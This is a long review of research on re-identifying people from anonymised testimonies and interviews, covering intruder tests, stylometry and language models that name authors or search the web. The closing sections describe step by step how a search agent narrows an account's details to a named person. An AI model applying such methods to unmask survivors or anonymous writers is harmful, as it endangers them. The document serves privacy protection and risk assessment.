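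On average, participants recognised the revealed attribute 48% of the time, only a little better than the 40% expected from random answers. Only 8% got all four right, while 14% got none. Location was the easiest to recognise, at 67%, and occupation the hardest, at 21%. Participants also often suspected that a comment revealed something it did not. Age, gender, education and frequency of chatbot use made no detectable difference.

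The researchers then told the participants what each comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it so that a model could no longer infer that information, without changing the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple instruction, succeeded 50% of the time. Rescriber, a tool that looks for explicit personal details, did no better than the participants. It found something to change in 78% of the comments. Among those, replacing details with placeholders blocked the inference in 24%, and using vaguer wording blocked it in 12%.

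To see why rewrites failed, the researchers looked closely at 124 of them.

| What the participant did | Share of rewrites | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded without changing the facts | 60% | 37% |
| Deleted words or phrases | 33% | 63% |
| Made a detail more general | 19% | 67% |
| Made the statement ambiguous | 11% | 71% |
| Added false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

*Strategies in the study by Wang and colleagues. Some rewrites used more than one.*

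The table overstates how often rewrites succeed in general, because the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of good and bad rewrites to examine. Its last two rows cover only 14 and 12 rewrites. But the comparison between rewording and the other strategies is still informative. Most people changed how the comment sounded and left the clue in place. One participant changed "driving them around" to "gave them rides", and the model still inferred that the writer was a taxi driver.

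Finding every clue matters more than rewriting fluently. In a comment about a ghost in a Munich palace, ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the references to an executed monarch and ornate halls, and the model still inferred the city. One participant successfully hid the city by changing the palace to a local ghost story spot, the monarch to a man and the ornate halls to plain halls.

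The participants judged a few sentences that they had not written and that described nobody real, so the results may not apply to someone checking her own story. Ilse would know things that no reviewer could, such as who saw her leave in the boots, but she might be no better than anyone else at predicting what a stranger could work out from the mention of a flood.

A numerical risk estimate does not always make people more careful. In the design study *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants imagined how a character would react to an AI estimate of the risk in a post he was about to publish. In nine responses, the character left the post unchanged. In one of these, he felt reassured because only about 20% of the population fitted the description.

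### A group procedure for survivors' interviews

Campbell, Javorka and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Science Guidance for Qualitative Research*, describe a much more careful procedure than a single read-through, which they applied to 32 interviews with survivors of sexual assault. According to APS Observer's *Practical Protections*, the survivors had pressed charges, and the US Department of Justice, which funded the research, required the team to deposit de-identified transcripts in a national archive. The team knew that a perpetrator might try to recognise a survivor from her interview, and that anyone could compare the transcripts with unredacted court records.

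To decide what to take out, the team first consulted people who understood those risks: the survivors, lawyers connected with the cases and advocates from a victim service agency. For each piece of information, the team considered who else would know it, how that person would know it, and what other records contained it. These questions go further than the rule the Oslo students used, because a detail counts even if only the perpetrator knows it. The team used the answers to write a codebook, a set of rules for deciding what to change.

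Next, a team of coders, some of whom had interviewed the survivors, went through the transcripts and proposed changes. UCSB Library's *Data De-identification*, a teaching guide that summarises the procedure, explains that the team should include people who know the data well and people who know it less well. The coders highlighted each risky detail, drafted a replacement and recorded every edit. Where possible they "blurred" a detail, for instance by replacing an age with an age range, and otherwise they deleted it. Two supervisors reviewed the proposals and could ask for more changes, and the group discussed each transcript until they agreed. Staff at the victim service agency then read every transcript to check whether anything else needed removing.

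The procedure brings together readers who know different things, which should reduce the gaps in knowledge they all share. Because they decide on the whole transcript as a group, they can also notice when two details that seem harmless separately are risky together.

The third phase of the procedure assesses whether the work is valid, using four standards from qualitative research that UCSB Library lists:

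- Credibility is confidence that the findings are accurate. Researchers can support it by spending a long time with the material and by asking people from the group under study to check the results.
- Dependability means that someone else could repeat the work consistently, with the help of the codebook, notes and record of edits.
- Transferability means that readers have enough information about the project to judge whether its conclusions apply elsewhere.
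- Confirmability means that the results reflect the participants' views and not the researchers' biases.

Meeting these standards can show that a team worked carefully, followed its own rules and listened to people with relevant experience. The reading by agency staff is the most direct check on the text, because people who know how assault cases unfold locally looked for anything that might still identify a survivor. But none of the four standards requires anyone to try to identify a survivor from the finished transcript, and none produces an estimate of recall. To estimate recall, the team would have needed something like a second group reviewing the same transcripts independently, or invented identifiers planted in the text to see how many the reviewers caught.

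An exercise in the library's guide shows how much identifying detail can remain after a careful edit. It uses an invented interview with a woman who launched a clothing line with a fashion company, which contains seven potential identifiers by the guide's count. The guide's sample answer removes the names of the woman, the chief executive, the company, the streaming service and a documentary, and makes the locations vaguer. It keeps the details that she launched a sustainable clothing line under her own name with a company in the southeastern United States, and that a documentary later exposed unfair labour practices at its suppliers in Southeast Asia. If the case were real, a search for documentaries about sustainable fashion might well lead to her.

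Psychologists disagree about how far to trust several layers of protection. APS Observer recounts a debate among three researchers who had shared data from a speed-dating study. Samantha Joel argued that the risk falls exponentially with each added safeguard, assuming that the safeguards fail independently. Her co-author Eli Finkel thought that relying on their own intuition, as they had done, might be too risky for most data about relationships. The nursing notes partly support his caution, since even clinicians who worked separately tended to miss the same things. Campbell's coders, supervisors and agency staff discussed their decisions or read transcripts that others had already edited, so their errors were probably even less independent.

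The survivors did not check the edited transcripts. They could ask for further removals, and two out of 30 did, but the team chose not to make them read about their own assaults again. APS Observer notes that in many studies participants would ideally review their transcripts. In this one, the decision spared the survivors distress but excluded the people best placed to know what the perpetrator would remember. An advocate may recognise a police station's name or a hearing date, but is less likely to know that a passing remark repeats something the survivor once said to the perpetrator.

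## Tests in which people try to identify the speaker

Campbell's team took great care over its transcripts, but nobody tried to identify a survivor from a finished transcript. In an intruder test, participants try to work out whom an anonymised text is about, so the result depends on what remains in the text, however much an editor removed.

### Why counting removed identifiers is not enough

Developers usually test anonymising software by measuring its precision and recall. Mozes and Kleinberg (2021), in *No Intruder, no Validity*, argue that these scores cannot show whether a text is anonymous. A tool could mask every name, place and date in a description of Margaret Thatcher and score very well, but if it left in "Iron Lady", most readers would still recognise her.

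They propose measuring how well a tool detects identifying details, how much useful information the text loses, and whether people can still identify anyone. They consider the last of these the whole purpose of anonymisation, yet researchers had ignored it. Researchers should encourage intruders, the people trying to identify the speaker, to use outside sources such as web search, perhaps with an incentive, but the intruders should have no private knowledge. A doctor who knows that only one patient has a certain condition would not qualify, nor would the foreman in Ilse's story.

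### Famous, obscure and invented people

Kleinberg, Davies and Mozes (2022) ran such a test in *Textwash* on their own software, which replaces names, jobs, places, dates and other identifying phrases with labels. They asked 401 people to write three short descriptions each, in the style of the opening of a Wikipedia article. The first described a very famous person, such as Emma Watson, the second a less well-known person with a Wikipedia page, and the third an invented person with a computer-generated name, job, age and country.

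Another 366 people, acting as intruders, each read ten anonymised descriptions from one of these groups. They said whether they could identify the person, who it was and what had revealed the person's identity. About three people read each description. A second experiment used 1,080 new descriptions of 20 celebrities, with about two readers each.

| Subject of the description | Descriptions identified |
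|---|---|
| Very famous | 18.25% |
| Less well known | 2.01% |
| Invented | 1.01% |
| Very famous, second experiment | 26.39% |

*Results of the two experiments by Kleinberg and colleagues.*

Kleinberg and colleagues consider the 1.01% and 2.01% rates the realistic ones, because few people who give research interviews are famous. Readers can recognise a celebrity from private facts that few strangers would know about someone like Ilse. One participant identified Kate Middleton from a sister in the public eye and an illness in pregnancy that the software had left unnamed.

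That is a good reason not to apply the celebrity rates to her, but the rate for invented people is too reassuring. An invented person has no neighbours, social media or local newspaper, so an intruder can find the name only if the software fails to remove it. The 1.01% therefore does not measure the risk from contextual details. The 2.01% is more informative because it concerns real people, although there were only ten of them. Ilse is as obscure to most readers as the invented people, but a search for the flood might still lead to her.

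The scoring probably lowered all the rates. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its letters matched the correct name, with 1 for a perfect match. They averaged the scores for each description and counted the person as identified if the average reached 0.75. If two of three readers gave the right name and the third left the answer blank, the average would be about 0.67 and the description would count as anonymous, even though one reader who recognises a survivor is enough to expose her.

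Kleinberg and colleagues also compared the descriptions that readers identified with those they did not. The software had removed slightly less of the text from the identified ones (21.5% against 22.9%). The rarity and predictability of the remaining words did not differ significantly between the two groups, so a data holder probably can't pick out the risky texts by measuring how unusual their wording is.

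### The same descriptions given to a language model

Patsakis and Lykousas (2023), in *Man vs the machine*, gave the 1,080 celebrity descriptions to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, without web access. It named the right person at the first attempt for 72.6% of the descriptions, compared with 26.39% for the human readers, and did better than they did on all 20 celebrities.

The comparison favours the model somewhat. It needed only one correct answer per description, whereas the human figure depends on the average of about two answers. The researchers also told the model that the subjects were celebrities and asked it always to name someone, while people could give up. Still, the model was clearly better at this task. The human answers had an average similarity score of only 0.42, so individual readers cannot have been right much more than 42% of the time.

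Patsakis and Lykousas also asked GPT-3.5 to anonymise the original descriptions itself. Given two guesses at each anonymised description, it still identified 68.3% of the subjects, compared with 79.7% from the Textwash versions.

These results show how well a model can identify people using facts it has already learned. Patsakis and Lykousas chose celebrities partly because the model's training data very likely included text about them. The model would have had little chance of naming Ilse without a search engine, so the test is almost no guide to her risk from a model that can search the web.

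### Clinical reports and court decisions

Other researchers have tested documents about people who are mostly not famous. European and Canadian regulators publish anonymised reports of the drug trials behind their decisions, and these can include narratives about individual patients. In *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, Branson, Good and colleagues (2020) tested a report on an eye drop for diabetic patients having cataract surgery. A specialist firm had removed or generalised details until the estimated risk of identification met the regulators' limit of 9%.

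A separate team then tried to identify the 500 patients in the United States, using methods that included death records, social media and freedom of information requests. After 145 hours of work, it had six possible matches (about 24 hours each), four from death records and two from social media. The team had low confidence in all six and verified none. In earlier tests on other data, about 23% of suspected matches had proved correct. At that rate, one or two of the six would be correct.

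The result is reassuring for that report. Branson and colleagues point out that it may not apply to patients with rare diseases, because diabetes and cataract surgery are both common. Employees of the trial sponsor's parent company and of the firm that did the anonymising co-wrote the paper, although an independent team searched for the patients.

Court decisions are closer to testimony because they recount particular events in detail. Deuber, Keuchen and Christin (2023), in *Assessing Anonymity Techniques Employed in German Court Decisions*, gave 54 law students up to 35 minutes per decision to recover masked details. The 50 published decisions contained 484 masked items, including names, places and dates. The students were fairly confident they had recovered 184 of them, and the researchers could confirm 120, about a quarter of all the masked items.

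Many of the recovered items were companies, public bodies or cities. Names of people made up 37% of the items that students could have tried to recover, but only 24% of the confirmed recoveries. The students relied most on news stories and on the websites of people and organisations in the case. When the researchers checked the answers, they most often traced a recovery to a detail that the court had left unmasked, such as an athlete's exact placing in a named tournament. Sometimes another court had published a decision in the same case with different items masked.

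AnGer, a project at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg that ended in 2025, developed software to anonymise court decisions automatically. *Assessing deanonymisation risk in unstructured text* (Evert, 2025), by one of the project's two leaders, divides the risk into three parts. The first is the share of texts in which the software misses at least one direct identifier, assuming that any such miss reveals the person. Researchers can measure this against texts carefully marked up by hand. The second is the risk from contextual details. In Evert's view, researchers can estimate this only by asking people to try to identify someone from the texts, because k-anonymity is impossible to calculate for free text. The third is the risk that the masking itself reveals information, as when a court shortens a name to its initials.

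*Sachbericht zum Verwendungsnachweis*, FAU Erlangen-Nürnberg's final report on AnGer, gives a recall above 99% for high-risk passages, such as names and addresses, in ten of eleven areas of law. The exception was intellectual property, partly because song titles and authors' names are hard to mask. According to the report, masking high-risk passages reliably protects people in local court decisions, but decisions from higher courts often need contextual details removed as well.

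To test the risk from contextual details, six people tried to identify those involved in ten local court decisions, chosen because they contained many such details. They had 35 minutes for each decision and identified no individuals, but they recognised an insurance company from the format of a reference number and a city from its table of average rents. They also made many false identifications, including one based on press reports of a similar accident that happened exactly a month apart from the real one.

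Ten decisions are too few to rule out a substantial risk. If one in four decisions of this kind were identifiable, a random sample of ten would still contain no identifiable ones about 6% of the time. The team also thoroughly anonymised 17 decisions in more prominent cases by hand. Attacks succeeded on a small number of these, mostly because the press had covered the case. Press coverage may also make a survivor identifiable if their abuser stood trial.

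### What raises or lowers the success rate

A short time limit lowers the identification rate. Deuber's students spent only about 16 minutes of each attack on outside sources, tried fewer than half of the masked items and complained that they needed longer. The Textwash readers probably had much less time, since they received £1.50 for ten descriptions. Even at £6 an hour, that covers only a minute and a half per description.

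Testing with only one intruder also lowers the measured risk of identification. On average, one law student recovered 45% of the items recovered by all the students working on the same decision, while two recovered 70% and four recovered 95%. A published testimony may have thousands of readers, so the speaker's anonymity depends more on the most capable and persistent readers than on the average one.

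Motive is hard to reproduce in an experiment. The Textwash readers and the law students were paid the same whether or not they succeeded, so they had little reason to continue once a text became difficult. A violent former partner might keep trying for months and might also break the law, whereas Branson's team ruled out criminal acts and did not buy stolen data.

Search tools can raise the identification rate considerably, but researchers do not always control or report their use. Mozes and Kleinberg wanted intruders to search the web, yet the Textwash paper does not say whether its readers could do so. If most readers relied on memory, they may have identified few of the less well-known people only because they had never heard of them. The law students could search the open web but had no budget for paid registers or archives.

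People identify the speaker more often when there are fewer possible subjects. The cannery foreman, for example, has only the cannery's workers to consider. If a publisher reveals which shelter or charity collected a testimony, the speaker is therefore easier to identify.

An intruder can also start with a list of named people and look for their records. d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, did this with Google search logs that EU law requires the company to share with competitors. They compiled public profiles of 98,501 people who had taken part in events such as conferences, then looked for their searches in the logs. Google confirmed matches for about 93 people (0.094%). The reverse approach, starting with rare details in the logs and looking for a person who fitted them, had a low yield.

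The difference between the two methods probably applies to narratives as well as search logs. In most tests on texts, the intruder starts with the text, as a stranger would. An acquaintance can start with a name and check whether the story fits. Branson and colleagues describe an earlier test on UK census tables in which all but one of the claimed identifications involved someone the intruder knew. Tests that exclude personal knowledge can therefore greatly understate the risk from a relative or a perpetrator.

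### A low success rate and a determined intruder

An average rate does not show how hard it would be to find one particular person. d'Entremont and colleagues judged the overall risk in the search logs insignificant because 0.094% was below the 0.47% limit they had set in advance. That limit took account of the legal and technical controls on who would receive the logs, and a published testimony has no such controls. Each confirmed match took about three hours of work and cost €105, excluding the cost of using Google's Gemini model. d'Entremont and colleagues concluded that this cost was too low to realistically deter an attacker.

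The same applies to the Textwash figures. Even if the 2.01% rate held for survivors' testimonies, casual, poorly paid strangers could identify about one person in a collection of 50. The rate is not an upper limit on how often someone could succeed by spending a weekend on a single account.

The older rates are also out of date as estimates of present risk. Branson's team spent 24 hours on each possible match, and that much labour used to discourage most intruders. Software can now do much of the searching, so an intruder who would once have given up after half an hour can leave an agent to continue. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and *AgentDoxx* (2026) study such attacks.

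Deuber and colleagues recommend that court staff work in pairs, with one person anonymising a decision and the other quickly trying to identify the people in it. A charity could do the same before publishing a testimony and would probably catch some obvious failures. The colleague trying to identify the speaker would now also need a search agent, preferably one that does not send the testimony to an outside company.

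## Whether writing style gives the speaker away

The intruders in these tests worked mainly from facts, such as an athlete's placing or an illness in pregnancy. An editor could remove every such fact from Ilse's account and still leave her phrase «so I can't», her sentence lengths and her way of saying things twice. Stylometry identifies authors by measurable language habits like these. *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to 1440, when Lorenzo Valla used textual analysis to prove that the *Donation of Constantine*, a decree supposedly granting the pope power over Rome, was a forgery.

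### How a program compares two texts

Older methods count features that a researcher has chosen. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025), in *A stylometric analysis of speaker attribution from speech transcripts*, describe a program that counts, among other things:

- short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech
- 390 function words, such as "the" and "of", and 69 function phrases
- average word length and sentence length
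- richness of vocabulary, including the share of words the speaker uses only once
- contractions, such as "that's", and their full forms

To compare two transcripts, the program calculates the difference between them on every feature. A statistical model, already fitted to pairs of transcripts with known speakers, weighs these differences and gives a score for whether the same person spoke both times. Function words are often good evidence because people use them whatever the topic.

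The program would probably miss Ilse's most striking phrases, because it tracks only sequences that occur in at least 10% of its training transcripts. Aggazzotti and Smith note that it therefore misses personal sayings, such as the Unabomber's version of "have your cake and eat it". An acquaintance would be more likely to recognise a saying than how often someone uses function words.

Newer methods learn the features themselves by training a neural network to turn each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts by the same author get similar lists. The network can learn topics instead of style, since each person tends to write about the same subjects. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained theirs on pairs of texts in which one author wrote about two very different subjects. A slower model then compares the anonymous text with each of the 100 closest candidates and reranks them.

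All these methods need other language from the same person. If an intruder can't obtain anything else Ilse has written, there is nothing to compare her testimony with. The foreman might have old text messages from her, while a stranger would have to find something she had posted. A language model may also have learned from a person's writing during training, so its user needs no samples.

The difficulty also depends on whether the task is to choose an author from a list or to check one suspect. A program given a closed list can pick the author whose style is closest, but it will pick someone even if the real author is not on the list. A verification test checks whether one particular suspect produced the text, and it can reject that suspect. Suppose such a test recognises 80% of true matches and wrongly matches 5% of other people. If an intruder already thinks there is a 50% chance that a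 suspect is the speaker, a positive result raises the probability to 94%. If the intruder runs the same test on all 40 people at the cannery, with no reason to favour any of them, each positive result has a 29% chance of being right. With 1,000 strangers, the chance is less than 2%.

An intruder who finds no good match should therefore decline to answer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* treats abstaining as the correct response when the author is not among the candidates.

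### From a hundred thousand blogs to no list at all

*On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues, 2012) was for years the standard demonstration of stylometry at scale. Its programs compared anonymous posts with the writing of 100,000 bloggers. They named the right author in about 20% of cases and put the right author among their top 20 guesses in about 35%. When the programs were allowed to give no answer, more than 80% of the answers they did give were right, but they correctly identified only about half as many authors.

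Agarwal and colleagues set a harder task in one respect, because the anonymous text and the known sample always differed in both topic and genre. When the texts had a median length of 581 words and there were more than 31,000 candidate documents, their system ranked a text by the right author in the top eight 48% of the time. When the median was 206 words and there were about 7,400 candidates, it did so 68% of the time. The best earlier system managed 26% and 34%. A model that compares meaning instead of style scored below 1% on both tasks, so topic cannot explain the results.

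The shorter texts included personal stories, so they are fairly close to testimony. But the researchers made sure that every author had another text among the candidates, and only 37 people wrote the material used for the short-text queries. Narrowing the search to eight candidates also doesn't identify the author, although an intruder could check eight people against the facts in a testimony in an afternoon.

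In 2026, writers began to report that a language model could identify them from their writing without a list of candidates or a web search. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. It also identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend got the same result for the column on his own computer, which makes it unlikely that the model was using her account details.

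Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, who had a similar experience. The model needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to name her, but as few as 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, from which she had removed some biographical details. The eulogy is the closest of these texts to a survivor's account and took the fewest words, though it may still have contained facts that helped. A blogger reports a weaker result in *Claude Opus can now identify an author from their writing*, where the model recognised him from writing on his usual subjects but not from a piece of short fiction.

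All three have published a good deal under their own names. Piper also tried passages by friends who had not, and the model failed to name them. But from one friend's chat messages, it guessed two other members of the same channel. Writing style can apparently reveal who someone associates with even when it doesn't identify them, which would matter to a survivor from a small community.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, tested this ability on a much larger scale. They gave models one text at a time, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. One collection contained 15,136 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55%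 of the reviews. When given the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, it named 76% of a sample of 2,000.

Success depended heavily on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen.

| Who wrote the text | Share identified |
|---|---|
| Reviewers the model rated as unknown to it | 0% |
| Reviewers it rated as most familiar | 76% |
| Reddit users with no other activity in that forum in the past year | 2% |
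| Reddit users with 1 to 50 posts there | 13% |
| Reddit users with more than 500 posts there | 69% |
| Fiction writers without a profile on the book site Goodreads | 4% |
| Fiction writers with more than 10,000 ratings there | 100% |

*Results for Claude Fable 5.2 in the study by Desai and colleagues. For Reddit, the model had to give the username.*

Someone like Ilse, a hairdresser who may never have published any writing, belongs with the lowest figures. A survivor who campaigns under her own name, or who has posted in a support forum for years, may be much closer to the highest, and her anonymous testimony would carry a risk that cannot be seen in its contents. Deleting the posts would not help against models already trained on them.

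The low figures may also rise. With the most computing effort, Fable 5.2 named about 8% of Reddit accounts it had rated as unfamiliar, compared with none at lower settings. The model also identified longer stories more often, with 43% of those over 4,000 words identified and 14% of those under 500, though each group had only about 30 stories.

An intruder can also use the model's stated confidence to tell which answers to trust. On the recent public texts, that confidence was 25% or more for about a quarter of the answers, and 87% of those answers were correct.

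These results reflect more than style, because a peer review also reveals what its author knows. Desai and colleagues tried to separate style from content using 34 recent research papers. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named an author for 12% of the papers when it was given five keywords and asked for two researchers who work on the topic. That rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. The gain from the full text could come from style, further content or both. A life story also mixes style and content, so the distinction may matter more to researchers than to the person the story exposes.

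### When the testimony was spoken

Most testimonies begin as speech. Someone transcribes the recording, and an editor often tidies the transcript. The speaker supplies the fillers, false starts and habits such as "you know", but does not choose the spelling or punctuation.

Aggazzotti, Andrews and Smith (2023), in *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?*, tested models built for written text on transcripts of phone calls. In each call, two strangers discussed an assigned topic for about ten minutes. Many people took part in several calls. The researchers removed the opening of each transcript, where people gave their names, and tested whether the models could tell if two transcripts came from the same speaker.

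At the easiest level, they paired transcripts without regard to topic. At the next level, pairs from one speaker always had different topics, and pairs from different speakers had the same topic. At the strictest level, each pair from different speakers was the two sides of a single conversation. The table gives the chance that a pair from one speaker scores higher than a pair from two speakers, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

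| What the model compares | Topic ignored | Same topic | Same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-character sequences | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Learned style, with some content | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Learned style, trained to disregard content | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Meaning | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.28 |

*Results of the 2023 tests, before any training on speech.*

Much of the apparent success in recognising speakers came from recognising topics. When the topic no longer helped, two of the three models that use style did little better than chance. The third did about as well as before, but it was never very good. Part of the drop may have another cause, since people in conversation tend to adopt each other's way of speaking. If so, an interview might also make a survivor's style slightly less distinctive.

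After further training on phone calls, the model that compares meaning rose to 0.94 at the strictest level of topic control, but it had probably learned to treat shared nouns as a sign of different speakers. Two people in one conversation used more of the same nouns than one person did in two conversations. On pairs with no control of topic, where relying on shared nouns in this way fails, the model scored only 0.53.

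A fairer figure is probably 0.75, the score of the learned-style model that was trained on ordinary pairs and then tested under the strictest conditions, since it had no chance to learn the trick. That score would help an intruder rank a handful of suspects but not pick one stranger out of thousands.

The program that Aggazzotti and Smith built in 2025 scored between 0.83 and 0.89 on the same calls. With topic ignored, its most useful evidence included "um", "er", "mhm", "you know" and laughter. But at the stricter levels, words such as "family" and "computer" strongly influenced its scores, and the researchers think the program was again using topic as a clue. They advise particular caution in criminal cases.

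Poor transcription offers little protection. In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025) ran five speech recognition systems on the calls. The systems got between 14% and 32% of the words wrong, yet attribution worked about as well as on human transcripts, and sometimes better. One reason may be that software writes down an unusual pronunciation as it sounds, while a person would correct it. When the team used a German system on the English calls, about 90% of the words came out wrong, but most of the attribution models still did roughly as well as before.

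In the same study, the learned-style model's score rose from 0.71 to about 0.79 when the researchers blanked out every noun, main verb, adjective and adverb, about 60% of all words. Content had been lowering the score because pairs from the same speaker always differed in topic. A gate that masks only names, places and dates removes far fewer words, so it leaves most of the stylistic evidence in place.

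Editing may do more, because a publisher who cuts the fillers, laughter and false starts removes some of the features that best identified speakers in the phone calls. Sentence structure and function words will partly survive. Comparing speech with writing is also harder than comparing two phone calls. Aggazzotti and Smith describe a 2023 competition in which programs had to match speech transcripts and interviews with essays and emails, and all of them did poorly. A stranger trying to match Ilse's testimony with her social media posts would face the same problem. Someone with recordings of her, or transcripts of earlier interviews, would have an easier task.

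### Disguise, translation and paraphrase

People can deliberately defeat older stylometric programs. In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked people with no training in the subject to hide their writing style. The programs then did no better than guesswork. Machine translation was not an effective disguise.

Deliberately disguising one's style is more practical for someone drafting a complaint than for a survivor answering questions about an assault, who would have to monitor her grammar while recalling what happened. Nor can a speaker disguise her style in a recording made years ago. The 2012 programs were also much weaker than current models.

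Software can instead rewrite the text afterwards. Staufer, Pallas and Berendt (2024), in *Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle*, built a tool for whistleblowers, who may be identifiable from the content and style of their reports. In one invented example, a misspelling of "receptacle" could point to an employee who often makes that mistake, and the word order suggests a German or Dutch speaker. The tool first estimates how risky each word is, and the whistleblower can adjust the estimates. It then removes or generalises the risky words, which leaves broken sentences, and a language model paraphrases the result into fluent, neutral prose.

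The team tested rewriting on film reviews by 62 people. A program named the right author 98.81% of the time before rewriting and 31.22% afterwards. Random guessing would succeed only 1.6% of the time, so plenty of evidence about the author remained. The rewritten reviews kept up to 73.1% of the original meaning, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

Paraphrasing worked better on the phone calls. In *Content Anonymization for Privacy in Long-form Audio*, Aggazzotti, Garg and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite one transcript in each pair, replacing personal details with invented ones and changing the length of the utterances. A program that matches transcripts by style then performed at about chance. Rewriting several utterances together worked better than one at a time. A small model that runs locally performed nearly as well as GPT-5, which is useful to a charity that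 cannot send testimonies to an outside company.

The intruder in that experiment had never seen any rewritten transcripts. The researchers warn that an intruder who had seen some could train a stronger program on them.

Newer models can also identify some authors from paraphrased text. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, to make texts less recognisable while preserving their meaning, then had two models try to name the authors. For one set of private peer reviews, the success rate fell from about 41% to 15%. For Reddit comments, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 17% to 10%. Paraphrasing protected stories and research papers least. These models use content as well as style, and a faithful paraphrase has to keep the content.

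### What a reviewer could notice, and what rewriting costs

The clinicians and law students in the earlier studies looked for names, dates, places and contextual details. Nobody scored them on style, so their results cannot show whether a reviewer would notice a speaker's style. A careful reader might well pick out "that's the long and short of it", but is unlikely to register how often a speaker says "of". A reviewer who has only one text by a person cannot tell which habits of style are peculiar to that person and which are common where she grew up.

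A reviewer could ask a model what gave the author away, but the answer may be unreliable. Piper found that the reasons models gave for naming her were often nonsense, and she suspects the models generated them afterwards. Desai and colleagues checked the factual claims in such explanations and found support for about 96% of them, but a claim about an author can be true without being the reason the model recognised the text. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used an agent's reasoning about news articles to guide rewrites of those articles, and report that this made the authors harder to identify. The explanations may therefore help reviewers find what to change, even if they do not accurately describe how the model works.

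For a survivor, the changes can remove what she wanted to say in her own way. Ilse's line about the road might become:

> I walked nine miles to the police station, and nobody stopped to help me.

The facts are all there, but the anger in «not a soul stopped, not a one» is gone. The team that paraphrased the phone calls acknowledges that rewriting can lose nuance, sarcasm and particular turns of phrase. GPT-5, their best model for preserving meaning, scored about 0.70 and 0.74 on two measures of similarity. An identical transcript would score 1, and models that failed at the task scored about 0.5. GPT-5 also cut the average utterance from 9.4 words and other tokens to 5.6. These figures don't measure whether the speaker would still recognise the account as hers.

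Rewriting may also make readers doubt that the account is real. In a sample tested by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the prose to AI in 81% of documents where a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the text. It correctly attributed the ideas to a human in 99% of them, but a hostile reader might consider only the finding that the prose was AI-written. A publisher that paraphrases testimonies would therefore do well to say so, and to keep a secure record linking each published version to its original. However, keeping the original can make it harder to treat the published text as legally anonymous.

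## Re-identification by language models with web search

The models that Desai and colleagues tested had no web access, so they mostly recognised people whose writing they had probably seen in training. Ilse has published nothing, so she would be very hard for them to name. A model that can search the web could also try to identify her by looking for public pages that record the same facts as her testimony.

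### From details to a name

A search agent works through a testimony roughly as a patient human researcher would. It first picks out facts that fit few people and that somebody else may have recorded. In Ilse's account, these include the flood and the cannery but not her dislike of brine. The agent then searches for pages that mention those facts and uses what it reads to choose its next search. A report of the flood may name the town, and a search for the town may turn up a news story about the cannery.

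Once it has some candidates, the agent compares each one with the rest of the account. It rules out a woman who left the cannery in 2011, for example, or one without children. If one candidate fits well, the agent names that person, often with a confidence rating and its reasons. If nobody fits, it should decline to answer.

A skilled investigator could do this re-identification by hand. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen and colleagues argue that models mainly make the work cheaper, since they rely on clues an investigator would also recognise.

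### The Anthropic interviews

Several teams have tried this on real interviews that Anthropic (2025), the company behind the Claude models, published on 4 December of that year. Claude had interviewed 1,250 people for 10 to 15 minutes each about how they use AI at work. Anthropic recruited 125 scientists, 125 people in creative professions and 1,000 people from a general mix of occupations through crowdworking platforms. All of them agreed to have their transcripts published, and Anthropic removed some identifying details from the transcripts.

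Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, studied the interviews with scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent project from first idea to final result. A model picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched for publications matching each project and rated its confidence in each match. Li checked the seven top-rated cases by hand and accepted six. Some of the works were theses, which have a single author and so identify the interviewee directly, while a paper with several authors only narrows the search to a small group.

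In the seventh case, the project was probably still under peer review. The agent had found earlier papers by mostly the same people, and Li expects the interviewee to be easier to identify once the new paper comes out.

Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Branson's team, which tested the report on the eye drop, spent about 24 hours on each possible match. The two kinds of document are too different for a strict comparison, but a four-minute wait would deter few people. Li had similar success with ordinary chat services that include web search, so the intruder needs no programming skills.

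The interviewer's follow-up questions made some projects much easier to identify, because people added a little more detail each time. Li said in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* (2026) that people may not fully realise how much they have shared. A sympathetic interviewer could easily draw identifying details from a survivor in the same way, and a reviewer who checks one answer at a time might not notice how much the answers reveal together.

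Lermen and colleagues ran their own agent on transcripts of 33 scientists talking about their past research. They judged that it named nine correctly and two wrongly. It refused or gave no answer for the other 22. They counted the two as wrong because the transcripts contradicted the scientists' public profiles in some ways.

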